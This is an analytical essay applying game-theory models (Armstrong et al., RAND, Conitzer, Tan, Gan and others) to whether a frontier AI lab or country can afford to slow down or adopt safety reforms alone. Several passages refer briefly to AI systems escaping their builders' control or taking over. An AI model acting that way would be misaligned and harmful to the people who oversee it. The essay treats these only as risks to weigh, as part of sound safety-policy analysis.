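Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a similar estimate of America's advantage in computing power, ten to one and growing. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China can still produce competitive models because training a frontier model takes only a fraction of a country's computing power. A shortage mainly limits how many approaches its labs can try and how widely they can deploy the results.

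By contrast, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 12–14 months to about two or three months, even while the United States was restricting China's access to chips. If so, a large advantage in computing power does not guarantee a long lead in capability. Parrack's case still holds, partly because it relies on running more AI as well as on having better AI. But running nine copies of a slightly worse model is less reassuring to someone who expects the best model to decide a conflict.

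One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power while the United States cannot. The ratio of 3.5 compares individual labs, so a merged Chinese project would be a stronger competitor. It would have more computing power than the leading American lab if China's largest lab now holds less than 29% of the national total. The nine-to-one advantage in running models would remain, but the advantage in research speed might not.

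Another objection is that export controls might fail during an American slowdown. Chinese manufacturing alone is unlikely to close the gap soon. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Imports and smuggling are the greater danger. If one lab's computing advantage over another fell from 3.5 times to 1.5 times, the same square-root conversion would reduce its speed advantage from 1.9 times to about 1.2 times. A plan that relies on computing power to keep a developer ahead during a slowdown therefore requires working export controls.

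The last objection is that the United States might misjudge the gap and let China pull ahead. Parrack's point about running more models partly answers this, because it holds even when the models are equally good. Whether American labs could then catch up depends on how much better AI speeds up research. In Gan's scenario, research is ten times as fast at the end as at the start for the same computing power. On that assumption, a Chinese lab would need a lead of about 28% of Gan's scale of progress to cancel a 1.9-fold American speed advantage. American labs could recover from a small mistake, but after a large one the Chinese lab would do research faster and its lead would keep growing.

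### What a lost lead costs

The standard account of first-mover advantage is *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery. It describes how a pioneer can stay ahead by learning from experience, protecting its inventions, buying up scarce resources before others want them, or gaining customers who would find it troublesome to switch. A pioneer can also lose its lead when followers copy its research at lower cost and wait to see which products people want, or when technology changes and leaves it committed to the old kind.

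Frontier labs have some of these advantages. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may be able to train their models directly on user feedback, which would favour labs that already have many users. Labs also reserve scarce computing power years ahead. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). But customers can switch models fairly easily, and the earlier examples of copying show that a lab's discoveries have little protection.

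Revenue is a rough measure of a developer's lead. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released its first Claude models the following March. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reports. OpenAI's was about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI's quarterly revenue therefore went from roughly two and a half times Anthropic's to less than Anthropic's in a year.

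The companies count revenue differently, which exaggerates Anthropic's lead. Anthropic includes the full value of sales through partners, and OpenAI does not. Axios explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that a widely reported figure of $70 billion a year for OpenAI had been adjusted to Anthropic's method, and that the unadjusted figure was about $50 billion. The same ratio would raise OpenAI's revenue for the quarter from $10 billion to about $14 billion. Anthropic would still be ahead, but by $3 billion instead of $7 billion.

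OpenAI's early start in the market evidently did not protect it for four years. The ease with which customers switch is encouraging for a first reformer that expects to win back lost customers, but it also means the reformer could lose them quickly. Both labs in the comparison kept producing frontier models, so the comparison cannot show how many customers would wait for a lab that had been behind for a year.

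A lab that briefly loses its lead loses some sales. If it stays behind for long, it may have less to spend on its next model and become unable to catch up. The risk is greater for a lab with large computing contracts, because it must pay for the chips even if customers leave.

### A three-month halt, worked through

Suppose all American labs stop improving their models for three months, and the AI Futures Project's estimates are correct. Let L be the lead before the halt, C the time the rival would need to catch a halted leader, and D the length of the halt. If the rival advances steadily, it closes a share D/C of the gap, so

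lead left = L × (1 − D/C)

Here D is 3 and C is 12, so the halt uses up a quarter of the lead. A lead of four months falls to three, and a lead of eight falls to six. Subtracting the full three months would have left one month and five months, respectively.

Now suppose one American lab halts alone for three months, with a two-month lead over its nearest domestic rival. That rival has its own research and can still learn from the other labs, so it needs only about two months to catch up, and C equals L. The formula gives 2 × (1 − 3/2), or −1, so the lab ends up a month behind. If it stopped for six weeks instead, it would keep a lead of about two weeks.

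A lasting slowdown needs more caution than a halt, because American labs would keep releasing models for China to copy. The safest assumption is that China keeps its full speed, which reduces the American lead by the full delay. Halving research effort, which delays a lab by 4.1 months according to the previous section's figures, would then leave the United States between zero and four months ahead of China.

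*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a much larger slowdown. From January 2027, AI companies could use at most 15% of their computing power to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay the start of rapid AI self-improvement by a year. A year's delay would put China four to eight months ahead if it kept its full speed. Even if China slowed as much as it would after a complete American halt, the delay would use up the entire lead. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to adopt a more durable policy.

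## Finding out whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

A lab that is a few months ahead loses its lead by delaying for a year only if its rivals keep going, which depends on what they stand to gain. In the simplest models of that choice, each side chooses once, without knowing what the other will do. Real labs can watch each other and respond, as the firms do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but most of the dispute over whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma is about the simpler models.

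### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later ones build on. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and the team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

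A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the next by Δ. The second team can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Its AI would then succeed with probability s − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can raise its safety to Δ/e without tempting the second team to overtake.

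With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, twice its lead, without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. The second team would have to accept a 70% chance of disaster to win, and it does just as well by letting the leader win. If enmity is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.3, because the second team would rather take almost any risk than lose.

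When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the number of teams matters too. With n teams, cutting safety slightly, by an amount ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

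| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, but not when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, meaning that skill matters more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a bigger field. Safeguards that barely slow labs down, like Anthropic's redesigned classifiers, make their situation roughly like one with a large µ.

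The information columns show how disclosure affects the risk. If a lab reveals how capable it is, a close rival learns that cutting corners might be enough to win. Disclosure raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the last row, but lowers it from 56% to 42% in the second row, where the teams mind losing less. The model covers only information about capability, so it doesn't give labs a reason to withhold safety methods or the results of safety tests.

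### RAND's two countries

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less effort to reduce risk.

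Whoever gets there first receives A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, whoever wins. This stands for the expected harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict. One country's expected payoffs are then:

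| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country stays at baseline | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

If the rival accelerates, the country bears the cost c whichever option it chooses, and accelerating is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B). This amount, g, is the value of the extra chance of coming first. If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating still gains the country g but also causes the cost c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when g is greater than c, and a stag hunt, which is a coordination game, when g is less than c.

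In both halves of this table, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, so g is 20. The halves differ only in the cost.

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| c = 10: country stays at baseline | 60 | 30 |
| c = 10: country accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| c = 30: country stays at baseline | 60 | 10 |
| c = 30: country accelerates | 50 | 30 |

If the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would prefer the 60 each gets when both hold back to the 50 each gets when both accelerate. If the cost is 30, each country does best by matching its rival. Either way, a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gets 20 less than if it had accelerated too, and is no safer.

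The same two numbers determine how much a country must trust its rival for holding back to be the better choice. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back gains the country c − g if the rival does the same and loses it g if the rival doesn't. It is therefore the better choice when p(c − g) > (1 − p)g, which simplifies to p > g/c. If g is 20 and c is 30, the country must think the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. If c is 60, the threshold falls to one-third. If c is 10, p would have to exceed 2, which is impossible, so the country does better by not holding back however much it trusts its rival.

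For a single reform, g is the value of the lost chance of winning, and c is the harm the reform prevents if both sides adopt it. A milder reform that reduces the chance of being first from 50% to 45%, rather than to 25%, has a g of only 4. If it still prevented a harm of 10, the first reformer would need to be only 40% confident that its rival would follow. But a mild reform usually prevents less harm, so a low g is not enough to show that adopting it first is worthwhile.

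Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the danger alike. Suppose instead that one rates the danger at 30 and the other at 10. The less worried country will accelerate whatever the other does, and the more worried one, if it knows this, will accelerate too. The first country to reform therefore cannot infer from its own view of the danger which game its rival is playing.

### Does a second racer add to the danger?

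In RAND's model, one country's acceleration is enough to cause the whole cost. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares that assumption with its opposite. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a benefit of 1 to the player who starts and none to the other, but it causes an expected harm of r to each of them. When both start, the expected harm to each is 2r if the harms add up, or r if they do not.

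| Expected harm, r | If the harms add up | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| 0.5 to 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Each does better by holding back, whatever the other does | Stag hunt |

When r is 1.5 and the harms add up, a player whose rival has already started expects −2 if it starts too and −1.5 if it holds back, so it does better to reform alone. If the harms do not add up, the player expects −0.5 if it starts and still −1.5 if it holds back, so it does better to start. No level of harm produces a prisoner's dilemma when the harms do not add up.

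Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two people sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. If either lights a candle, the house could burn down. Neither would light one if they lived alone, but a person whose housemate lights candles every night gains nothing by sitting in the dark. Conitzer suggests the habit might have begun with tiny candles that were harmless. AI labs may likewise expect each other to race because they all raced when the systems were weaker.

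Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two assumptions. The answer also seems to depend on the danger. Two labs selling models without safeguards give criminals two chances to find a usable one, and each lab faces lawsuits over its own model. But if a certain kind of AI would escape anyone's control, a second lab building it may add little to the risk.

### Would a rushed win be worth having?

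People who expect a prisoner's dilemma often point to the size of the prize. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, quotes a 2024 passage in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind", which would make any arms-control agreement unstable. The essay also quotes Hunter Ash, who rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without using it, but Ash thinks building AGI and using it are the same act, so the loser has no chance to retaliate. On this view, deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

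The essay's reply is that the winner may not enjoy its victory. Let W be the value of winning with an AI one can control, and suppose that losing to such an AI is equally bad, at −W. With probability q the winner loses control, and both sides suffer a loss of D. If nobody builds the AI, both get 0. A side that builds alone expects

(1 − q)W − qD

This is below zero when q is greater than W/(W + D), and the side then prefers restraint if its rival is also restrained. That threshold is 10% if D is 9 times W and 1% if D is 99 times W. Ash's 50% threshold applies only to someone who thinks the harm of losing control is no greater than the benefit of winning. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind decline to give a number but say it is not zero.

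The algebra is right, but the threshold is only the point at which an agreement becomes possible. If the rival builds anyway, building is still better, because a side that holds back faces the same qD and cannot win. By the earlier calculation, a side should hold back only if it thinks its rival's chance of holding back is more than (1 − q)W/(qD). With q at 10% and D at 9 times W, that figure is 100%, so any doubt that the rival will hold back would restart the race. A 50% chance would be enough only if D were more than 18 times W. The essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

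It also gives a lone builder the same chance of losing control as the winner of a race, though a lone builder could take more time. Suppose the chance is 10% in a race but 3% for a side building alone, and D is 10 times W. Building against a restrained rival is then worth 0.97W − 0.3W, or 0.67W, and the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. If D is 20 times W, the game becomes chicken, in which each side prefers to build if the other holds back and to hold back if the other builds. A lone reformer then does better than it would by racing, because its restraint lets the rival slow down.

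The value of winning is also disputed. A commenter on the essay says that an individual leader may hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death, which makes W very large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that W is smaller than people think, because rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and an AI that improved itself quickly might escape the control of the country that built it. They therefore lower the payoff from racing against a restrained rival from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. But their other payoffs are 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone, so racing is still as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, and a country with any doubt about its rival would race.

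Their case depends more on another claim, that if one country races, its rival becomes more likely to race. One-shot models leave this out because neither side can influence the other's choice. In other models, such as that of Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, one developer commits first and can influence the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing little in frontier systems and many leading models were open-weight. That evidence has weakened, since some Chinese labs now keep the weights of their best models private.

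### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that two rivals can race however terrible the outcome might be. Each is deciding whether to deploy AGI first. The prize is worth V, and deploying costs I. With probability π the AI is safe. Otherwise both sides suffer a loss of D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

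- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same whether a side leads or follows, so it cancels out when the side compares the two. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, whatever the size of D. But deploying is worthwhile in itself only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

Suppose π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 100. A side would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. If the prize is worth 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20, so each side tries to lead. Raising D to 400 raises the threshold of 37.5 to 112.5 but leaves the threshold of 12.5 unchanged. Tan concludes that a serious but survivable accident would not stop the race merely by convincing everyone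 that the danger is greater.

This comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. With a prize of 25, each side gets 0 if both wait, which is better than leading. If that option is available, Tan's numbers describe a stag hunt. Tan excludes it because the model concerns a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. RAND's model covers the choice before the race, and its cost term cancels out in the same way once the rival accelerates. The two models therefore agree on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race, so the dispute is over whether the rival will race.

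Tan's assumption becomes more plausible as the prize grows. Once the prize exceeds 37.5, deploying is worth the risk, so each side may expect the other to deploy at that point and try to do so slightly earlier. But in Tan's model, time spent on safety research also raises π. When π is 95%, the suicide region shrinks from 12.5–37.5 to about 10.5–15.8.

A lab that considers itself safer than its rivals has a further reason to race. Suppose it puts its own chance of a safe result at 80% and its rival's at 70%. Following then means an expected loss of 30, and the lab would rather deploy first even if the prize were worth almost nothing. This "saviour premium" grows with D, so the labs most worried about AI may be the least willing to slow down alone. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. The reasoning also suggests a reform that requires little sacrifice and should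 make later ones easier. A lab that shares its safety methods raises its rivals' chance of a safe result, so it has less to fear from falling behind.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. Tan proposes that developers deposit money and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification, because a penalty on the deployer alone does not cancel out. A deposit of twice D would make a developer wait as long as a planner who counted both sides' losses would, though Tan accepts that nobody could afford to insure against global ruin with a deposit. Sharing the prize also helps. If the follower gets a quarter of it, the lower threshold in the example doubles to 25, and if the two split it equally, neither gains by going first.

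### A leader that stops while its rival races

The models in the last four sections put the two sides in equal positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives one side a lead and finds cases where the leader should pause even though the follower keeps racing. In its model, pausing means full safety, while a side that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. Losing control harms both sides, and the model measures that harm relative to the value of a safe win.

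Its formulas give three outcomes for two equal rivals when the winner takes everything and there is little technical uncertainty. Both race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever it expects the other to do.

If the leader instead has a 95% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it does better by pausing whatever the follower does, because racing adds little to its chance of winning and brings the 15% risk. Racing against a paused leader raises the follower's chance of winning from 5% to 19%, so the follower will race unless the harm is at least 3.9 times the value of a safe win. The leader's chance of winning then falls by 14 percentage points, but it is still better off than if it had raced.

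American labs are at most two months ahead of one another, so this would not help them much. The United States may be better placed against China, if its advantage in computing power protects its lead as well as Parrack thinks.

### Questions to ask about a particular reform

The same two rivals can be in a prisoner's dilemma over one reform and a stag hunt over another, so the payoffs have to be worked out separately for each reform.

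| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reform prevent harm to the reformer even if rivals race? | It may be worth adopting alone | Its value depends on rivals following |
| If both sides adopt it, does it prevent more harm than the lost chance of winning is worth? | Stag hunt: assurance about the rival can be enough | Prisoner's dilemma: only a penalty, a shared prize or a common rule will help |
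| Does the rival rate the danger as highly? | Verification may persuade both to hold back | The rival may race whatever the reformer does, so evidence of the danger has to come first |
| Can both sides still choose not to deploy? | A greater shared danger strengthens the case for restraint | A greater shared danger deters nobody |
| Is the reformer far enough ahead that racing adds little to its chance of winning? | It can afford to hold back alone | It should limit the delay or make it conditional |

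A lab that screens conversations for help with biological weapons gives up almost none of its chance of being first, because the redesigned classifiers use only about 1% more computing power. They also reduce the harm the lab's own model can do, and the public and the courts would blame the lab for that harm. The lab therefore has good reason to adopt the classifiers even if no rival does.

Halving research to reduce the chance of losing control of a future model is a harder case. On Gan's assumptions, it would delay the lab by about four months, which is longer than its likely lead over American rivals. If one of them built the dangerous model instead, the lab would suffer the same catastrophe. If the race is a stag hunt, a promise to slow down for as long as the others do would be suitable. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, the others would break such an arrangement even if they trusted the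 lab completely, so the lab would need a rule that binds them all.

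## Predicting how rivals respond when one developer commits to restraint

A lab that slows down alone improves its rivals' chances of winning, but it may also give them less reason to hurry. One-shot games leave out this second effect. But if one lab commits first and its rivals believe it, they choose their own speed expecting a slower competitor, and the first reformer's loss depends partly on their choice.

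Economists who have modelled how rivals respond to one developer's restraint disagree, largely because they make different assumptions about how that restraint changes the total danger.

### A commitment that makes rivals slow down

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that shifts resources to safety lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm, but it develops AGI more slowly and is less likely to reach it first.

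When more firms in this race share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, which makes catastrophe more likely. Beyond a certain number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

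Tan's "suicide region" is based on the same comparison. A lab that leaves a race in this region gives up its chance of winning but still bears most of the danger.

Extra resources change from helpful to harmful once the market exceeds that same number of firms. With few firms, giving each one more resources can make AGI safer, because they spend some of them on safety. Limiting everyone's computing power could therefore raise the risk in a market with only a few labs.

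The most important result for a first reformer is that if one firm can convince the others that it will spend more on safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this works only in some environments.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. It is much simpler than their model but has the same tradeoff. Two labs have equal budgets. One spends a share x of its budget on speed, and its rival spends a share y. The first lab wins the race with probability x/(x + y). If a lab wins, the chance that its AI causes a catastrophe equals the share it spent on speed. Each lab values a safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 0, and a catastrophe at −1.

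If the first lab wins, it expects (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x. If its rival wins, it expects −y. Weighting these by the two labs' chances gives

payoff = [x(1 − 2x) − y²] / (x + y)

The value of x that makes this as large as possible is

x = √(1.5y² + 0.5y) − y

If both labs follow this rule, each spends 20% on speed. The table shows what happens when one of them commits to less.

| | Lab's speed share | Rival's speed share | Lab arrives first | Catastrophe | Lab's payoff | Rival's payoff |
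|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 20% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lab commits to 10%, rival ignores it | 10% | 20% | 33% | 17% | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Lab commits to 10%, rival responds | 10% | 15.5% | 39% | 13% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Lab commits to 5%, rival responds | 5% | 12% | 29% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.52 |

The rival slows down for two main reasons. If it kept spending 20% on speed, it would now have a two-thirds chance of arriving first, up from a half, so its own carelessness would cause the catastrophe more often and it has more to gain from safety. Losing is also less dangerous, because the other lab's AI is now half as likely to end in disaster.

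Committing to 10% raises the lab's payoff from 0.20 to 0.22, even though the lab becomes less likely to win. Committing to 5% lowers the payoff to 0.18. The rival gains more than the reformer in both cases, so each lab would prefer the other to go first.

The gain also depends on the commitment being hard to reverse. Once the rival has slowed to 15.5%, the lab would do best to go back up to about 18%, which would raise its payoff from 0.22 to 0.27. A rival that expected this would not slow down as much.

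Adding a third identical lab makes the commitment less worthwhile. Without a commitment, all three labs spend 25% on speed, and each has an expected payoff of zero. If one halves its share to 12.5%, the others reduce theirs only to 22.5%, and the reformer's payoff falls slightly below zero. A smaller cut, to 20%, would still leave the reformer a little better off.

### When the most reckless developer sets the danger

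In an earlier model, one developer's caution has no such influence over the danger. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, several players choose how tightly to restrict their own version of a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which helps a player win. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses.

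A player that is more careful than its rivals therefore lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the danger, even if only one of those rivals is reckless. It does better by loosening its restrictions, so in any equilibrium without random choices, all the players choose the same level of restriction. That level depends only on the player that values winning most.

Polborn works out an example in which the danger rises in direct proportion to how loose the restrictions are. Let N be the number of players, v the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α the degree to which the contest favours the most powerful technology. In the safest equilibrium, as long as the players restrain themselves at all, the chance of catastrophe is

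1 / [1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)αv)]

Suppose the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, so v is 0.1. If α is 3, two players accept a 6.7% chance of catastrophe. If α is 30, so that a small advantage is often decisive, they accept 42%. With α still at 30, three players accept 39% and ten accept 21%, because slightly loosening restraint is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals.

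Adding competitors therefore reduces recklessness in this earlier model but increases it in the 2026 one, although Polborn worked on both. In the earlier model, the players have no shared pool of resources to divide, and they lose only power by tightening a restriction. Any prediction that rivals will behave more safely because there are more or fewer of them depends on assumptions like these.

Going first can still be useful in Polborn's model because players who move in turn reach the safest equilibrium. If they choose at the same time, they could end up in another equilibrium, which always exists, where everyone is as reckless as possible.

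The model fits dangers where one poorly safeguarded product is enough to cause harm. Criminals who want help with a cyberattack can use whichever capable AI system has the weakest safeguards, so one lab's vetting of its customers may stop few attacks while a rival sells a similar system to anyone.

### What a month's delay costs a racing lab

Gan, whose formula turns a cut in research into a later arrival date, uses it in a contest between labs. The contest has three equal labs, and each lab's AI contributes a third of the danger when they all work at the same speed. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and an earlier arrival improves a lab's chance of winning it. For the first lab, that chance is

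p₁ = exp(−κT₁) / [exp(−κT₁) + exp(−κT₂) + exp(−κT₃)]

T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the labs' arrival dates in months, and κ measures how much an early arrival helps. Gan uses a κ of 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(0.9), or about 2.5. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three arrive at the same time. A head start therefore helps but does not decide the contest, as in a market where customers can switch to a later model.

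If any lab's AI causes a catastrophe, every lab gets nothing. Otherwise each lab keeps a business worth B, and the winner also receives the prize, Π, which is worth 3B in the main scenario. A lab's expected payoff is

(chance that no catastrophe happens) × exp(−rT) × (B + Πp)

The discount rate, r, is 0.25% a month and reflects a preference for receiving money sooner.

Now suppose one of three level labs is considering a delay of one month.

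1. Its chance of winning falls by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points. With a prize of 3B, that costs it 0.05B. It was expecting 2B, its business plus a third of the prize, so it loses 2.5%.
2. Discounting costs it another 0.25%, for a total of 2.75%.
3. In return, the lab has learned more about safety by the time its AI becomes dangerous. But it produces only a third of the danger, so its delay does a third as much good as a delay by all three labs would. The delay pays only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the total danger by three times 2.75%, or 8.3%.

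Danger here means the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period. Lowering it by 0.01 raises the chance of survival by about 1% of its current value. In the main scenario, three racing labs have a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe. At the break-even point, one lab's delay raises that to about 25.7%, just enough to offset the lab's lower chance of winning.

Gan calls the 8.3% a hurdle and compares it with the hurdles in two alternatives. In the first, a lottery awards the prize, so speed does not help anyone win. In the second, a common rule sets the same research effort for every lab.

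| | Cost of a month's delay | Share of the danger counted | Hurdle | Computing power used for research | Months to arrival | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 2.75% | One third | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but a lottery awards the prize | 0.25% | One third | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | All | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

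A delay under the common rule doesn't change any lab's chance of winning, because all the labs are delayed together. The only loss is that future payoffs are discounted for arriving later, and the labs share the whole benefit. When labs race, the benefit needed to justify a delay is 33 times as high. A lab can therefore refuse to slow down alone and still sincerely support a rule that would slow everyone.

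In the model, labs would also choose the same pace as under the common rule if they all released their capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance a shared frontier. Gan treats this as an ideal, since real releases come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish.

### Whether rivals slow down, hold steady or speed up

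In Gan's model, one lab's restraint affects its rivals' choices only by improving their chances of winning. This has two opposite effects on a rival. A month's head start shifts its chance of winning more as that chance gets closer to a half, which makes speed more attractive. But the rival also expects a higher payoff, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe, and the same shift is worth less in proportion. As a share of its expected payoff, a month's head start is worth

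κ × Πp(1 − p) / (B + Πp)

When one of N labs restrains itself slightly, this value falls and the rivals slow down only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). If Π/B is smaller, they speed up, and if the two are equal, they keep the same pace.

With two labs, a rival slows down whatever the size of the prize. With more labs, rivals slow down only if the prize exceeds a threshold: 3B for three labs, 8B for four and 15B for five. The main scenario has three labs and a prize of exactly 3B, so rivals do not react to a small restraint. With four labs and the same prize, rivals would want to speed up, but in the calibrated model they could not, because all four labs already use the maximum of 95% of their computing power for research.

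A smaller prize would make the race less dangerous but would not improve how rivals respond to restraint. If the prize were worth only B and κ stayed the same, three labs would use about 8% of their computing power for research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49% instead of 75%. But the prize would be below the threshold, so if one lab held back a little, the others would speed up slightly.

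Large restraints by one lab slow its rivals in the main scenario. Gan holds one lab at a reduced research share, lets the other two adjust theirs from 50%, and compares the result with a rule that holds all three at that reduced share.

| Reformer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance under a common rule | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
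| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

If one lab nearly halts, its rivals move from 50% to 35%, which delays their arrival by only about two months. The two rivals are still competing with each other, and with the reformer almost out of the contest, each has nearly a one-in-two chance of the prize. By the formula above, a month's head start is then worth 2.3% of a rival's payoff instead of 2.5%, which lowers the rival's hurdle from 8.3% to about 7.6%.

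Most of the fall in risk comes directly from the reformer. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, removing nearly all of one lab's danger would have lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 61%. The rivals' response lowers it by another four percentage points. The figure of 27% therefore depends heavily on the assumption that each lab produces a third of the danger. If the reformer's own systems were much more dangerous than its rivals', its restraint would reduce the risk more.

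Rivals may also speed up after a reform that makes everyone's AI safer. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive at every lab would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old speed. But they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Faster development also offsets between a quarter and a third of the benefit of larger improvements. A lab that publishes its safety methods should expect rivals to offset some of the benefit by speeding up, although most of it remains.

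### What the reformer loses

Gan's formulas also give the reformer's chance of winning. A lab that halves its research arrives 4.1 months late, which lowers its weight in the contest to exp(−0.075 × 4.1), or about 0.735, while each of its two rivals keeps a weight of 1. Its chance of winning therefore falls from 33.3% to 0.735/2.735, or 26.9%. The same method gives a lab that arrives a year early a 55% chance, which matches Gan's own figure.

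| Reformer's research share | Months to arrival | Chance of the prize if rivals do not respond | Chance if they respond as in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | 33.3% | – |
| 25% | 22.1 | 26.9% | – |
| 10% | 28.2 | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| 5% | 33.1 | 13.8% | 14.5% |
| 0.06% | 69 | 1.1% | 1.3% |

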